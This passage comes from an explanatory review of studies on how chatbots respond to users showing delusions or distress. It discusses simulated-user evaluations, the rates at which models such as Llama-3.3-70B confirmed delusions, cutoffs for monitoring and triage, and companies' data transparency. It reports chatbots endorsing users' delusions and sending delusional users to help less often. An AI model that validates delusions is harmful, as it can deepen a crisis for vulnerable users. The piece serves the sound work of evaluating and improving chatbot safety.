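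The study also has the comparison that the Moore study lacks. Each fictional person appears in two versions, with the same level of distress at each stage, but only one version holds a delusional belief. If a chatbot responds differently to the two, the belief is the likely reason.

Two raters with training in clinical psychology checked a sample of the simulated messages. Their labels agreed well with the intended level of distress (weighted kappa 0.81) and less well with whether the message was meant to be delusional (0.57). If some of the "delusional" messages don't read as delusional, the study probably underestimates the effect of delusion. Five other people checked the judge model's ratings of the chatbots' replies in 180 exchanges. Their agreement with the model was good for the safety measures (Krippendorff's alpha 0.72 to 0.82) but poor for empathy (0.31 to 0.55).

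Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61%. In the distress-only conversations, every model stayed below 6%. In the last stage, the small model OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users to help in 37.2% of replies, but in only 8.3% when the users were also delusional.

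When asked to rate the distress before replying, the models chose "moderate" for at least 88% of delusional users' messages in that stage. A model can therefore label a message correctly and still respond to it badly.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in both studies, endorsed delusions in 11.9% of its replies in DelusionEval, more than twice its rate in Aquilina and colleagues' simulated conversations. The different definitions and judges may explain some of the gap, but DelusionEval's real conversations may also be harder than invented ones, because they were chosen for another chatbot's failures. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated messages are more stylised than real ones and that 16 turns is short compared with the reported cases. Their design supports a causal claim about how a user's delusion changes a chatbot's replies, at least in simulation, but not about how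 the replies affect people.

A team could combine the two methods by starting from a real conversation and having a simulated user continue it. This would keep some of the real history while letting the simulated user respond to the new model.

### Monitoring and triage

Moore and colleagues suggest that if companies used the tool to monitor conversations as they happen, crisis workers could review the flagged ones and step into the chat. They add that many participants went through repeated crises, so giving out a helpline number may not be enough.

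In research, false alarms and misses distort an estimate in opposite directions and can partly cancel out. In monitoring, each has its own cost. If p is the probability that a message comes from someone in danger, flagging it is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a real case is 99 times as bad as having a reviewer read a harmless message, the company should flag any message with more than a 1% chance of being a real case. If a flag instead sends police to someone's home, a false alarm may be 25 times as bad as before, which raises the threshold to about 20%. A company therefore needs different cutoffs for different responses, and weak evidence is enough for a chatbot to ask whether the user is safe.

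The Moore study's high cutoffs suit research better than this kind of screening. A company would also have to calibrate the annotator's scores before using them in the formula.

Low cutoffs create a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose a service handles ten million messages a day, 1,000 of them from people in danger. An annotator that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest produces about 51,000 flags a day. At 20 seconds per flag, reading them would take 35 people working eight hours a day, and 98% of the flags would be false. A second, more careful model could screen the flags first, but it would also miss some real cases.

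A chatbot may not be able to do the screening itself. When Aquilina and colleagues had models judge whether a user was delusional, OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages that were only distressed.

Detection may not always be the main difficulty. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks, though this doesn't show that OpenAI was running them on his conversations at the time, or how often they flag ordinary users. The finding suggests that a company should track flags over a person's whole history, because a month of flags is more worrying than a single flag. To find out whether stepping in helps, the company would again need a comparison, for example between two kinds of response assigned at random.

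### Company statistics that outsiders can't check

Only chatbot companies have the data to say how common a behaviour is among all their users, and they publish little that would let outsiders check the figures. OpenAI, for example, did not report precision or recall with its estimates of psychosis and suicidal planning.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. The reports would include borderline cases, in which worrying use led to no reported harm, because these could reveal early warning signs. They also want companies to publish safety results whatever the outcome. The researchers have some ties to the industry, since OpenAI and Google provided free use of their models and OpenAI also made a gift.

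Companies have a serious reason not to release logs. People tell chatbots things they may have told nobody else, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. The DelusionEval team used software to replace names and other identifiers, then had eight researchers read the windows for details it had missed. The team withheld the longer histories because it could not anonymise them reliably.

Researchers can request the shorter windows under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026). It allows only non-commercial research and forbids sharing the data, trying to identify participants, or linking the data to other sources in ways that could identify them. The dataset's page lists 725 windows and 18 codes, but the paper's results use 677 windows and 16 codes (counting a window once for each code it is used for), so anyone repeating the test needs to check which version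 they have.

Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding error rates. A table showing that clinicians confirmed 180 of 300 flagged messages identifies nobody. A company could also let outside researchers apply their own codebook to conversations on its servers and take away only the totals. Somebody would still have to read private messages, but reading a few hundred under strict confidentiality would be enough to detect a serious problem with false flags. Outsiders would also depend on the company for a fair sample.

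### What a study should publish

| What to publish | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| The codebook, with every rule and example | Whether a code covers what its name suggests |
| The full prompt, exact model version, settings and dates | Whether another team could repeat the labelling |
| True and false positives and negatives for each code, separately for flagged and random messages | Precision, misses and the corrected prevalence |
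| How the team drew the validation sample, and how many messages came from each participant | Whether the error rates apply to all the logs |
| The codes, cutoffs and main comparisons that the team fixed in advance | Whether it chose them after seeing the results |

Moore and colleagues published their codebook, their prompt and the counts for each code, so readers can see which codes the model applied badly. But the paper separates flagged messages from random ones only for all codes combined, and it doesn't report when the researchers chose each cutoff.

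Fixing choices in advance matters because Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for most of their hypotheses just by changing the model or prompt. A team can explore some participants' logs freely, write down its codes, cutoffs and comparisons, and then test them once on the logs it set aside. A study with only 19 participants would have very few left for the test, so it may have to present its comparisons as exploratory.
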